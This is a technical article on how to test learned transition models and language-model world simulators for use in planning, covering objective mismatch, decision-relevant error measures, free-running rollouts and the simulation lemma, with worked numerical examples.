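# Testing learned world models and sequence predictors for planning

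## Learned transition models, sequence predictors and what planning needs from them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from rewards. In model-based reinforcement learning, the program uses its experience to learn a model that predicts how its surroundings respond to its actions, then uses that model to decide what to do. The model is useful only if those decisions turn out well in the actual environment. The field has developed tests of this, including tests of whether a planner will pick actions that look good only because the model is wrong.

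Language models are trained to continue text, but they can also simulate an environment, because text can describe an action and its result. Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, tested GPT-4 on a benchmark of text-game transitions and found it an unreliable simulator. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, document how quickly using language models this way has spread since 2025. The Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, presented language models trained on more than ten million recorded interactions to simulate terminals, websites, phones and other software, so that agents can practise in the simulation. These agents learn from the simulator's mistakes as well as its accurate predictions, so researchers need to know which of the older tests they can run on such systems and what they have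 to add first.

### States, actions and returns

In the formal setting, an agent acts in an environment that is in some state at each step. The state is everything about the environment that affects what happens next. The agent takes an action and receives a number, the reward, and the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the old state and the action. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a distribution over actions, for each state. Often the agent sees only a partial view of the state, called an observation, and has to choose actions based on its history, which is the observations and actions so far. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) therefore defines a policy as a mapping from histories to distributions over actions.

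The agent's aim is a high return, the total reward of a run. Later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so that the return is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

and a policy is as good as the expected value of this sum when the agent follows it.

The discount factor γ determines how far ahead an agent has to look. Suppose the agent can take 1 point now, or walk for ten steps and collect 2. With γ = 0.9, the later reward is worth 2 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.70, so the agent should take the single point. With γ = 0.99, the later reward is worth about 1.81, so the agent should walk. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ). This sum is called the effective horizon, and it is 10 for the first discount and 100 for the second. Rewards beyond the horizon still count. At γ = 0.9, about 35 per cent of the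 sum comes from after the tenth step. A planner with γ = 0.99 therefore needs a learned model that can predict consequences on the order of a hundred steps away. Tasks for language agents often replace the discount with a cap on the number of turns and a single reward for success, and the cap then determines how far ahead the agent has to look.

### A learned model and its two uses

A transition model gives the probability of the next state or observation, given the current state or history and an action. Engineers can write one by hand from the rules of a game or the laws of physics. A model estimated from recorded interaction is a learned transition model, which is what "world model" usually means in reinforcement learning. A sequence predictor is trained to give the probability of the next token from the tokens before it. Researchers also use "world model" more loosely, saying that a sequence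 predictor contains one when its internal workings seem to do the job of a transition model, even though no one set it up as one. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, count at least six kinds of object now called world models, including video generators. For planning, a transition model differs from a sequence predictor in that it takes an action as an input.

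A planner is any procedure that uses the model's predictions to choose actions. It can search at decision time by proposing several action sequences, running each through the model and choosing the one with the highest total predicted reward. In model predictive control, a variant of this search, the agent executes only the first action of the chosen sequence, observes the result and plans again, so new observations keep correcting the model. *RLVR-World* (2025) applies this to web agents, with a language model predicting the pages.

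Alternatively, a policy can train inside the model. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy over many simulated runs to earn more simulated reward, and the agent later acts from the policy without searching. Choosing an action then takes little computation. But the policy trains without real observations, which creates ample opportunity for model exploitation, the choice of behaviour that scores well only because the model is wrong.

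### How a language model becomes a transition model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. It is usually trained to minimize log loss, which for each token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Using natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 for a token with a probability of one half and 4.6 for one with a probability of one in a hundred. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before, so the summed loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the text.

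The next-token objective does not distinguish actions from other text, but a record of interaction can be written as text that lists the task, the first observation, the first action, the second observation and so on. Zhu points out that next-token prediction on such records teaches a model two things. It learns which action tends to follow a given history, which is a policy, and which observation tends to follow a given history and action, which is a transition model. Whether a user gets the policy or the transition model depends on whether the prompt ends just before an action or just after one. Zhu cautions that ordinary pretraining on text does not guarantee reliable predictions for unfamiliar interventions or over long interactions.

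A small invented text game shows the steps. The player stands in a kitchen and has to open the garden door.

1. The prompt tells the language model to simulate the game, lists the commands that the game accepts and gives the first observation: "You are in a kitchen. There is a closed drawer, a doormat and a locked door."
2. The planner appends an action, "open drawer", between markers that show where an action begins and ends.
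3. The language model continues the text: "The drawer slides open. Inside is a brass key." It stops at the marker that closes an observation.
4. A parser, which is a short ordinary program, turns the sentence into facts that a planner can use (drawer open, key in drawer) and rejects output that describes no legal state.
5. A success check supplies the reward, here 0, because the door is still shut.
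6. Action and observation join the history, and the planner tries "take key" and then "unlock door with key". The model writes that the door swings open, and the check returns 1.

With γ = 0.9, the predicted return of this three-action plan is 0.9², or 0.81. But in the real game the key may be under the doormat. In that case the model's answer was fluent and consistent with the preceding text but wrong, and nothing in that text revealed where the key was. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, use a closed drawer as an example of such hidden state. For two of their five environments, the household game ALFWorld and the science game SciWorld, they show the world model more than the agent sees by putting a full description of the initial state into its context. In the other three, the model had only the history and general knowledge to use.

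Published systems differ in what the model predicts. In *From Word to World*, the model predicts the next state and a success signal, which is 1 if the task is complete and 0 otherwise. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, it predicts only the next observation. *Qwen-AgentWorld* formats the agent's actions as user messages and the environment's responses as assistant messages, so standard next-token training fits the probability of the next observation given the history and the action. When agents then train on everyday computer tasks simulated by the model, a separate verifier supplies the reward using a written rubric for each task. This avoids errors from having the model predict the reward, but the verifier still judges an outcome the model generated, so mistakes in that outcome can make the reward wrong.

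The form of the output varies too. Some of the systems in the 2026 survey by Li and colleagues have the model write only what changes, because a web page can run to thousands of tokens while a click changes a handful of elements. In others, the language model writes a simulation program, which then serves as the transition model.

### Prediction, usefulness to a planner, and planning by the model itself

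Discussions of world models in language models tend to conflate three questions: whether the model predicts well, whether a planner can use it, and whether the model itself plans. Tests from model-based reinforcement learning mainly address the second.

Prediction is the easiest to measure. After fine-tuning on recorded play, a seven-billion-parameter model in *From Word to World* predicted the next state and success signal exactly in 99.87 per cent of ALFWorld steps and 79.05 per cent of steps in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Such averages can overstate how well a model predicts the effects of actions, because when an action leaves the state unchanged, the model can succeed by copying the current state. In the text-game data that *RLVR-World* uses, every model does much better on those steps.

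*Beyond State Consistency* (2026) proposes instead that a prediction is useful to a planner if the agent makes the same decision from the predicted state as from the real one, even if the two texts look different. Results in *Qwen-AgentWorld* suggest that a simulator can be useful for training even where its predictions are inaccurate. On the team's own benchmark, where a second language model grades each prediction against the real output, web search is the worst domain, with a best score of 37.82 out of 100, against 68.49 for software engineering. Yet simulated search produced the team's largest gain from training agents in a simulator. The simulator invented fictional worlds and, as instructed, kept complete answers out of its search snippets. Its invented pages would be useless for predicting what a real search engine returns, but an agent trained in these worlds rose from 34.02 to 50.31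 on WideSearch, a test of gathering facts from the real web. The same agent trained against a live search engine reached 45.6 over the 60 training steps compared.

The result for tool use was the opposite. The simulator scores 68.24 at predicting the responses of software tools, but when it had no detailed instructions about the environment's hidden state, agents trained in it slipped from 32.4 to 31.5 on the Tool Decathlon benchmark. When it had such instructions, and was also told to inject errors and withhold some results, they reached 36.1. So the simulator's usefulness depends on both the model and its prompt. These are the developers' own experiments, and they measure how well the trained agents did, not whether the simulator predicted their returns correctly.

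Testing whether the model itself plans requires looking at how it acts. The Qwen Team trained a model to predict observations, then ran it as an agent with no further training. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, rose from 33.25 to 39.55. When its written reasoning explicitly forecast the environment's response, the forecast was right 78.3 per cent of the time, up from 69.9. The team takes this as a sign of an internal planning step. It may be one, but a correct forecast followed by a sensible action does not establish that the forecast guided the action, and the same training could simply have taught the model more about terminals. Using the model with an outside planner does not require settling this question, because a model could supply usable predictions without planning.

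### The parts of a planning test

Yu and colleagues recommend that anyone who offers a world model for decision-making declare a "decision contract": the family of tasks, the class of policies, the form that actions take, the horizon and the intended use. They recommend this because no single score holds for every use. A model may be wrong about a great deal and still give the right values for the policies in question, an idea formalized as value equivalence. In practice, a test of planning needs five parts, and a language model trained only on general text has almost none of them.

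| Part | What the test uses it for | In a plain language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marked actions | Changing the action while the history stays fixed | Missing: text reports actions among other events, with nothing to set them apart |
| Reward or goal | Ranking one course of action above another | Missing: log loss scores the text, not the outcome |
| Set of policies | Fixing whose behaviour the model has to be right about | Implicit at most: a blend of the people and characters in the training text |
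| Planner | Finding the actions that the model rates highest | Missing as a separate procedure |
| Real environment | Measuring the return that the chosen actions really bring | Available for a game or a terminal, not for text in general |

The kitchen game shows that markers, a success check and a simple planner are easy to add. Even with markers, a record of what players did is not by itself evidence of what would happen if someone set the action from outside, written do(action).

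Choosing the set of policies takes more thought. Li and colleagues used a single agent, GPT-4o, to collect the training runs for four of their five environments, so their world models were trained mostly on situations that GPT-4o's actions lead to. A planner will try actions that GPT-4o would not, and a test limited to the actions GPT-4o would take would miss the world model's errors on the others.

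The real environment is the hardest part of a planning test to supply. A tester can run a shell command and compare the output with the model's prediction, or restart a text game and try a different action. But most of the text that a language model learns from describes or records events that happened once, such as a news story or a conversation, and nobody can rerun them with different actions. The tester therefore has to choose a narrower world, such as one game or one operating system, and the result applies only to the model as a simulator of that world.

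## Prediction error and planning success

The easiest test of a transition model uses only recorded interactions, so the tester does not need an environment to rerun. The tester holds some records out of training, gives the model each true history and action from them, and compares its prediction with the observation that followed. This is a one-step test because the model never continues from its own output. When states are lists of numbers, the usual score is mean squared error, the average squared difference between predicted and recorded values. If the model gives probabilities, as every language model does, the usual score is log loss.

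Even a perfect model has some log loss if the environment is partly random, so the informative measure is excess loss, which is the model's expected loss minus that of a model with the true probabilities. A model with no excess loss on any possible history and action is correct, and any planner can use it. Real models have errors, and held-out loss averages those errors over the actions in the records, but a planner compares actions that include ones the records rarely contain.

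### A safe route and a shortcut

Suppose a delivery robot can take a safe route, which succeeds with probability 0.6, or a shortcut, which succeeds with probability 0.2. It took the safe route in 99 per cent of its recorded trips. Model A correctly predicts 0.6 for the safe route but predicts 0.9 for the shortcut. Model B correctly predicts 0.2 for the shortcut but predicts 0.5 for the safe route.

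If success has true probability p and a model gives it probability q, the expected excess log loss is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. On a shortcut trip, model A's excess is 0.2 ln(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.1), which is −0.301 + 1.664, or 1.363 nats. Only one trip in a hundred is a shortcut trip, so this adds 0.0136 to A's average. On a safe-route trip, model B's excess is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5), which is 0.1094 − 0.0893, or 0.0201 nats. B pays this on 99 trips in a hundred, for an average of 0.0199.

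| | Truth | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success on the safe route | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Success on the shortcut | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Average excess log loss (nats) | 0 | 0.0136 | 0.0199 |
| Route that a planner picks | Safe | Shortcut | Safe |
| Real success of that route | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Model A has the lower loss, but a planner that uses it takes the shortcut, which has a predicted success rate of 90% and an actual rate of 20%. A planner that uses B takes the safe route and succeeds 60% of the time. B underestimates the safe route's chance of success on every trip, but still ranks it above the shortcut, and this planner needs only the correct ranking. A model that gave the safe route a success probability of only 0.21 would still lead to the right choice, although its excess loss would be about 26 times A's.

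A larger test set would not change the ranking, because 0.0136 and 0.0199 are already the expected losses. A different mix of trips could change it. B would have the lower loss if shortcuts made up more than about 1.5 per cent of the records, while A would have a perfect score if there were none. Averaging over all the trips hides A's error on shortcuts, but the error is easy to find when the routes are scored separately. A test set of 1,000 trips contains about ten shortcut trips, of which about two succeed, whereas A predicts nine.

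### Objective mismatch

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named the problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. A program trains its model to make the recorded next states likely, then uses the model to collect reward, but the training objective doesn't account for reward. They traced the practice to system identification, the branch of engineering that fits models to physical systems. Engineers in that field collect data over the whole range of states and actions, assume practically unlimited amounts of it, and expect a model accurate enough for any task. These assumptions don't hold in reinforcement learning, because it tries to learn from few interactions and its data cluster around what the current policy does.

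One study tested how closely a model's likelihood tracks the reward a planner earns with it, using two standard simulated tasks: cartpole, balancing a pole on a moving cart, and half cheetah, making a two-legged figure run. It trained 1,000 models for cartpole and 2,400 for half cheetah, ran a planner with each, and averaged the reward over ten trials. It then compared that reward with the model's likelihood on expert runs, runs collected by the learning algorithm itself, and samples from across the whole state space. Planners tended to earn more reward with models that had higher likelihood on expert runs, but with wide scatter. There was no clear trend for samples from the whole state space. A held-out score is therefore more informative when the held-out data resemble good behaviour, but a tester who already has expert runs has less need of a planner.

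The mismatch also appeared within a single training run. When Lambert and colleagues trained probabilistic cartpole models on data from the whole state space and tested the planner after every pass through the data, reward peaked at a very different point from where validation loss was lowest. Keeping the version with the lowest validation loss, a common practice, would have meant using a worse model for control.

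They also attacked a working cartpole model that earned a reward of 176. They searched for changes to its last layer, about 1 per cent of its parameters, that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. They found a version that earned 98 and had a slightly better likelihood than the original. This proves that a good likelihood does not guarantee good control. It does not show how often ordinary training produces such a model, because they searched for a bad one deliberately. The scatter across the thousands of normally trained models is better evidence of how often that happens.

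One proposed remedy gives more weight in training to transitions close to an expert's path. This improved cartpole performance when data were scarce. Results varied more with larger datasets, and when the training data lay too close to the expert's path, the planner did worse because it had no reliable predictions for small deviations. The method also needs the expert path in advance. A later proposal, *Mismatched No More*, trains the model and the policy together on one objective, a lower bound on the real return. Its abstract describes two ways in which a model's error can fail to reflect its usefulness: an agent may seek out the few states where an accurate model is wrong, or behave in ways that never expose the errors of an inaccurate one.

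### Errors in the variables that a decision uses

If the location of errors matters more than their total, a tester can try to measure only the errors that affect decisions. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) did this in *Not All Errors Matter*, using a small grid world in which they knew exactly which parts of the state were relevant. The agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal within 60 steps. Twelve numbers describe the state, and six of them matter to the task: the positions of the agent and the key, whether the agent has the key, and whether the door is open. The other six, which include a colour and the position of a wandering object, have no effect on reward or on anything that leads to it.

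Their decision-relevant prediction error is a weighted squared error,

DRPE = average over start states and steps of Σⱼ wⱼ (ŝⱼ − sⱼ)²

where sⱼ is the true value of variable j, ŝⱼ is the model's prediction, and the weights wⱼ add up to 1 and are zero for irrelevant variables. Total error is the same formula with equal weights on all twelve. Both scores average over ten steps in which the model continues from its own predictions, so they already include some of the errors that build up over rollouts.

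Wang, Fan and Huang controlled where the errors fell by adding random noise to the true rules of the grid world, in 48 combinations of relevant and irrelevant noise. They also trained seven neural networks on recorded transitions, and ran all 55 models with a standard search planner. They then calculated the rank correlation between each error score and planning success. Rank correlation is 1 when two orderings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and a useful error score should come close to −1. The correlation was −0.25 for total error and −0.84 for DRPE. Two of the noisy models had nearly equal total errors, 0.151 and 0.152, but the first succeeded in 97 per cent of runs and the second in 37 per cent. All of the first model's added noise was in irrelevant variables.

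Part of this result follows from the design. The planner uses only the six relevant variables, so noise in the others cannot change its choice, which the paper acknowledges is true by definition. The figure of −0.25 also depends on how much irrelevant noise the experimenters added. Among the eight models with no irrelevant noise, total error and DRPE rank the models in the same order. The experiment therefore shows that total error can be badly misleading, but it doesn't establish how often this happens with models that nobody has deliberately corrupted.

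Only the seven trained networks provide evidence on that question, and neither score predicted their success. Both scores had a rank correlation of +0.43 with success, where a useful score would have a negative correlation, though seven models are too few to establish much. The network with the lowest DRPE, 0.011, succeeded in 4 per cent of runs. Its training had ignored the irrelevant variables altogether, so its rollouts drifted into states unlike any in its training data. In a separate case study, a network trained only on random movements had small average errors on every variable and never reached the goal. Random movement rarely picks up the key, so the network had not learned that event, and it scored every plan that went through the door as hopeless. An average over states gives little weight to an event that happens once in a run, even when the whole plan depends on it.

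The weights also depend on the task. When Wang, Fan and Huang changed the task so that the colour showed which of two goals was safe, the success rate of a model with noise in the colour fell from 97 to 82 per cent. A model with the same amount of noise in an irrelevant variable stayed at 97 per cent, even though its total error was higher.

They then tried to estimate the weights from data, as a researcher who didn't know them would have to. They learned a value function, which estimates the future reward from each state, and measured how much it changed when they altered each variable. The estimated weights gave 39 to 42 per cent of the total weight to irrelevant variables, and the resulting DRPE had a correlation of −0.24 with success, no better than total error. A rough, hand-written list of relevant variables works well as long as it leaves out the irrelevant ones. For the 48 noisy models,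 dropping three of the six relevant variables left the correlation at −0.98, while adding the colour variable weakened it to −0.45. The tolerance for omissions is partly an artefact, because the experimenters had added noise to all six relevant variables at a common scale, so the error in any one of them could stand in for the error in the rest.

### Three checkpoints of LeWorldModel

Prediction error and planning success also diverge in tests on models that learn from images. These tests add no artificial noise, but their results have more possible explanations. LeWorldModel (Maes et al., 2026) is a latent world model. Its encoder turns each image into a list of 192 numbers, the latent state, and its predictor estimates the next latent state from recent ones and an action. The planner tries many action sequences and picks the one whose predicted final latent state is closest to that of a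 goal image.

Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, rebuilt the system for its simplest environment, where a dot moves between two rooms joined by a door. Singh compared three checkpoints, or saved versions of the model: the original release, one from an early training run and one from a run after fixing errors in the data processing. The table shows one-step error relative to the error from assuming that nothing moves, so lower is better. Each goal is taken from a recording, 25 or 100 frames after the start.

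| Checkpoint | One-step error | Success, goal 25 frames ahead | Success, goal 100 frames ahead | Frames of context |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singh's early run | 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 1 |
| Original release | 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 3 |
| Singh's corrected run | 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 3 |

For near goals, success rises as prediction error falls. For far goals, the least accurate checkpoint succeeds most often by a wide margin. The other two overshoot and end farther from the goal on average than a policy that acts at random. Giving the planner 150 steps instead of 50 raises the least accurate checkpoint's success rate to 80 per cent, but the others reach only 14 and 26 per cent. Singh writes that choosing by one-step error would have selected the worst of the three checkpoints at this distance. The table shows that it would have selected the second best, which succeeds 20 per cent of the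 time, compared with 54 per cent for the best.

Prediction accuracy may not be the cause of the differences in planning success. Singh points out that the least accurate checkpoint is also the only one given a single frame of context, and three checkpoints are too few to separate the two effects. The early and corrected runs also differed in learning rate, the weight on one loss term and how actions were encoded. Each figure comes from one training seed and 50 episodes. With so few episodes, the differences for near goals are not statistically established, but the least accurate checkpoint's advantage for far goals is. The far goals are also unusual, because the policy that collected the recordings had reached its own target in only 91 of the 6,056 recordings long enough to supply a far goal.

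Singh's follow-up paper, *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), offers another explanation, that the planner measures distance badly. On a reproduction of the same system, the predictor's error 75 steps ahead was still only 0.189 times the error from assuming that nothing moves, and the planner never looks more than 25 steps ahead. But squared distance in the latent space stops rising with true distance at about 80 units and falls beyond about 120, in an arena about 192 units across. When the goal is far away, a plan that moves farther from it can therefore look like progress, even with a perfect predictor. A replacement distance measure improved planning on Singh's own model, but on the originally released weights it scored 34 per cent, against 70 per cent for a simpler linear measure. A tester who sees only that planning failed cannot tell whether the fault is in the transition model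 or in the score that the planner applies to its predictions.

### Errors that change the order of candidate plans

*When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) separates planning failures caused by the model from those caused by the planner's cost function. The researchers fixed a set of 128 candidate action sequences for each starting state and executed every one in the simulator. For each sequence, they had the model's predicted cost, the cost computed from the true outcome, and the physical result. If the planner chose badly from the predictions but would have chosen well from the true outcomes, the failure comes from the model. If it would have chosen badly even from the true outcomes, the failure comes from the cost function.

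With the candidates fixed, they could also ask which prediction errors matter. If a model overestimates the cost of every plan by 10, its choice does not change. Suppose three plans have true costs of 1, 2 and 3. A model that predicts 11, 12 and 13 has a mean squared error of 100 and picks the best plan. A model that predicts 1.6, 1.5 and 3 has a mean squared error of about 0.2 and picks the second best. Rescaling all the costs by a positive factor is equally harmless. The decision-relevant residual (DRR) is the error that remains after the best such correction:

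DRR = the smallest value, over all a > 0 and all b, of maxₖ |aĉₖ + b − cₖ|

where ĉₖ is the predicted cost of plan k and cₖ is its cost computed from the true outcome. The chosen plan can cost at most 2 × DRR more than the best one. To see why, apply the correction to the predicted costs. It does not change which plan has the lowest predicted cost, and each corrected prediction is now within DRR of the truth. The chosen plan's true cost can exceed its corrected prediction by at most DRR, that prediction is no higher than the best plan's, and the best plan's prediction can exceed its true cost by at most DRR. In the example, the DRR is 0 for the first model and about 0.53 for the second, so the second model's choice can cost at most 1.07 more than the best plan. It actually costs 1 more.

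Lu and colleagues used a root-mean-square version of this quantity in their experiments. They continued training six pairings of a released model with a task, using three recipes for each, which gave 18 configurations. Training reduced the prediction error in all 18, but it significantly improved the choice of plan in only 7, as measured on the states set aside for development. Two configurations show the difference most clearly, one for pushing a block into place and one for moving a cube. Squared error fell by 23 per cent in both. On the block task, the DRR fell by 19 per cent and training closed 57 per cent of the gap between the starting model's choices and choices made from the true outcomes. On the cube task, the DRR fell by 3 per cent and training closed 8 per cent of the gap. Across all 18 configurations, the improvement in choices had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the reduction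 in DRR and 0.61 with the reduction in squared error.

Squared error was therefore still useful here, and the 18 configurations are not independent cases because they were built from six model–task pairs. The measure the researchers had named in advance was simpler, how often the model puts two candidates in the right order, and it reached 0.73. Better choices from a fixed set also did not always lead to more successes. In the block-pushing configuration that had closed 57 per cent of the gap, success over whole runs went from 91 to 90 per cent, which is within noise, although the block ended closer to its target.

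Squared error can fall so far without affecting choices because much of it is common to all the candidate actions. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits latent prediction error into a part shared by every candidate action and a part that differs between actions, and finds that the shared part dominated in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. Lu and colleagues found that bad predictions caused more wrong choices than bad costs did for every starting model they tested. This seems to contradict Singh's diagnosis, but they looked at outcomes 25 steps ahead, and Singh's distance measure fails mainly for goals that are far away.

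### What changes when the prediction is text

Token log loss gives every token the same weight, so it can favor a model that is worse for planning. Suppose an observation has 40 tokens, of which one names the object in the drawer, a key, and the other 39 are routine description. Model C gives each routine token a probability of 0.95 and the key 0.1. Model D gives each routine token 0.85 and the key 0.9. C's total loss is 39 × 0.051 + 2.30, or about 4.3 nats, and D's is 39 × 0.163 + 0.11, or about 6.4. C scores better because it predicts the game's routine wording better, but a planner that samples from C predicts the key only one time in ten. On web pages with thousands of tokens, routine tokens outnumber the important ones by far more.

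The same weighting affects confidence scores. In *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the agent sees the world model's prediction only when the geometric mean of its token probabilities passes a threshold. In an invented example, model C writes "coin" with probability 0.9 in place of "key", and its confidence is about 0.95. Model D writes "key" with the same probability, but its confidence is about 0.85. A threshold between the two would pass the false prediction and block the true one. The score doesn't account for which tokens matter, although in practice low token probabilities may often accompany factual errors.

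Exact match, which Li and colleagues describe as the main one-step measure for text world models, is too strict when the tester applies it to whole observations. *MemWM* (2026), a paper on text world models that retrieve stored facts, gives the example of a kitchen in which a clean mug is on the countertop and an apple is inside a closed fridge. A faithful paraphrase of that description gets no credit. The common alternative, word F1, measures how many words two texts share and usually ignores their order. If the model swaps the mug and the apple, its description contains exactly the same words as the true one, so its word F1 is perfect.

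Accuracy still matters. In a small experiment on recorded text-game steps, Zhang and colleagues gave the same agent no predictions, noisy predictions or perfect ones, and counted how often its action matched a teacher's. Compared with no predictions, perfect predictions raised the match rate and noisy ones lowered it. However, a better average score on text is weak evidence that the predictions have improved where an agent uses them.

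Relevance weights would address this, but choosing them requires a specific task. In a simulated shop, the price matters if the customer has a budget, and the colour matters if the customer asked for red. A language model trained on general text has no such task. Weighting every field to cover every possible task does not help, because the score then approaches total error. The grid world showed how much a single irrelevant variable can weaken the ranking in that case.

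### Scoring the fields that the next decision reads

A researcher can score only part of the observation for a chosen task. *MemWM* does a version of this with its Structured State Fidelity score. A program extracts facts or fields from the predicted and true observations, compares them and adds up the results with fixed weights. For shopping pages, a rule-based parser extracts items such as product identifiers, prices and options. For the household and science games, a small language model extracts the facts, which introduces further errors. The fields and weights are set for a whole benchmark, not for each task, so when an agent is looking for a mug, its world model's score still counts the apple's location. The paper reports gains in both fidelity and agent success, but its full agent also receives stored advice on which actions to choose, so the success figures do not show how well the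 fidelity score predicts planning success.

A stricter version would fix the goal first. In the kitchen game of the previous section, where the player has to open the garden door, the next decision depends on where the key is, whether the player holds it and whether the door is locked. The tester writes a parser for those three fields, gives the language world model a true history and an action, and samples perhaps 100 continuations. For each field, the share of continuations with the right value estimates the probability the model assigns to that value, regardless of how the rest is worded. The negative logarithm of that share, with a small correction in case the share is zero, is a log loss for that field alone.

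The tester should also report this loss separately for each kind of action and for rare, decisive events such as finding the key. In the two-route example, giving the routes equal weight reverses the ranking, with an excess loss of 0.68 for model A and 0.01 for model B. If the game can restart from the same state, the tester can try every legal command there and check whether the model ranks the results correctly, as Lu and colleagues did in simulation. When the reward comes only at the end, nearly every command earns 0 and there is no order to check, so the tester needs a finer score, such as the number of subgoals completed.

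Field scores are reliable only if the tester's list includes everything that affects the planner. A search program that reads three parsed fields cannot react to anything else, but a language model acting as the planner reads the whole observation, so an invented object or a misleading sentence outside the list may change what it does. Wang, Fan and Huang recommend counting everything the planner reads as relevant, which for a language model means scoring nearly all of the text. A list drawn up for the next decision also omits facts that matter only later, such as where the player left a mug ten moves ago. Like any test on recorded actions, field scores don't cover actions missing from the records.

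## Long rollouts and replay in the real environment

In a one-step test, the model always predicts from a true history. A planner that looks several steps ahead cannot do this, because those steps have not happened yet. Instead, it adds each of the model's predictions to the history and uses the extended history to get the next prediction. This is called a free-running rollout. A model can do well on the one-step test but badly in these rollouts.

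For example, suppose the key in the kitchen game is under the doormat, but the model predicts that it is in the drawer. A one-step test counts one error, at "open drawer". It then supplies the true observation, an empty drawer, and the model correctly predicts that "take key" fails. In a free-running rollout, the invented key stays in the history, so the model predicts that "take key" works, the door opens, and the plan earns a return of 0.81, when its real return is 0. Every prediction after the first is reasonable given the false history before it.

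*Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) splits the error in a simulated reward into two parts. The response error, the only part that one-step tests measure, is the simulator's error when it starts from the true distribution of states. The state-displacement error is the further change from starting it in the states its own earlier predictions led to.

A tester can run a model freely on recorded data by feeding it the recorded actions and its own predicted observations. But once the model departs from the record, the recorded actions may stop making sense. For example, the player in the record may lift the doormat to find a key that the player in the simulated game already has. The tester learns more by letting an agent choose its actions inside the model and then trying those actions in the real environment.

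### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, limits how much small one-step errors can distort a predicted return. One-step error here is total variation, the amount of probability that would have to move to turn the model's distribution over next states into the true one. Let d be the largest total variation at any state and action. Assume rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model has the correct reward function. The argument then takes five steps.

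1. Fix a policy, and let E be the largest gap, over all starting states, between its real expected return and the return that the model predicts.
2. The return from a state is the immediate reward plus γ times the expected return from the next state. The immediate rewards agree, so any gap comes from the second part.
3. The model misplaces at most d of the probability of the next state. Returns lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so this changes the expected return by at most d/(1 − γ).
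4. Even from the correct next state, the model's prediction of the remaining return can be wrong by up to E.
5. Therefore E ≤ γ(d/(1 − γ) + E), and solving for E gives E ≤ γd/(1 − γ)².

The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), appears squared because the model can make a new error at every step, and each error can affect all the rewards that follow. Errors in the predicted reward are less harmful because, if they are at most r, the bound grows by r/(1 − γ), which has only one factor of the horizon.

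If d = 0.01, the model misplaces at most 1 per cent of the probability at any step. With γ = 0.9, the bound is 0.9 × 0.01/0.01, or 0.9, out of a maximum return of 10. With γ = 0.99, it is 0.99 × 0.01/0.0001, or 99, out of a maximum of 100. For the same model, the bound is useful at the shorter horizon but rules out almost nothing at the longer one.

Part of the problem is the proof. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the recursion charges the model for another d of misplaced probability at every step, even when the total already exceeds all the probability there is. They track the overlap between the real and predicted distributions instead. At least a fraction 1 − d of the overlap survives each step, so after t steps it is at least (1 − d)ᵗ. After 100 steps with d = 0.01, simple addition leaves no guaranteed overlap, while the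 product leaves 37 per cent. With correct rewards, their bound is

E ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − d))

which gives 0.83 at γ = 0.9 and 49.7 at γ = 0.99.

This bound is the tightest possible using d alone, because a simple example reaches it. In the real environment, the agent gets a reward of 1 at every step forever. The model is identical except that, at each step, the agent has a 1 per cent chance of falling into a state with no reward and no exit. At γ = 0.99, the real return is 100 and the model predicts about 50.3.

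The planner may underestimate the best policy and overestimate the one it picks, so the chosen policy can fall short of the best by twice the error bound for a single policy. At γ = 0.99, this shortfall can reach 99.5 out of 100. One response is to keep rollouts short enough that the accumulated error stays small.

Language agents often have a cap on turns and a single reward for success. By the overlap argument, the error in the predicted success probability is then at most 1 − (1 − d)ᵀ for a cap of T turns. With d = 0.01, this bound is about 10 percentage points for 10 turns and 39 for 50 turns.

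### Average log loss and worst-case error

To use the lemma, a tester needs d, but a language model comes with a log loss. Pinsker's inequality connects them. If K is the excess log loss in nats at one particular history and action, then

total variation ≤ √(K/2)

so an excess of at most 0.0002 nats everywhere guarantees d ≤ 0.01. The difficulty is the word "everywhere", because a held-out loss is an average over the records.

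The delivery robot's model A has an average excess of 0.0136 nats, so by Pinsker's inequality its average total variation is at most 0.08, but its error on the shortcut was 0.7. A much lower average would still allow large errors on rare actions. If a model's average excess is only 0.0002 nats and one action makes up one record in 10,000, that action alone could have an excess of 2 nats, at which the inequality allows a total variation of 1, the largest possible. The average sets no limit on the error for an action that never occurs in the records.

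*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second version of the lemma that uses the average model error and adds a term for the divergence between the policy being evaluated and the policy that collected the data. This version helps when the two policies are similar, but planners are used to find better behaviour than the data contain.

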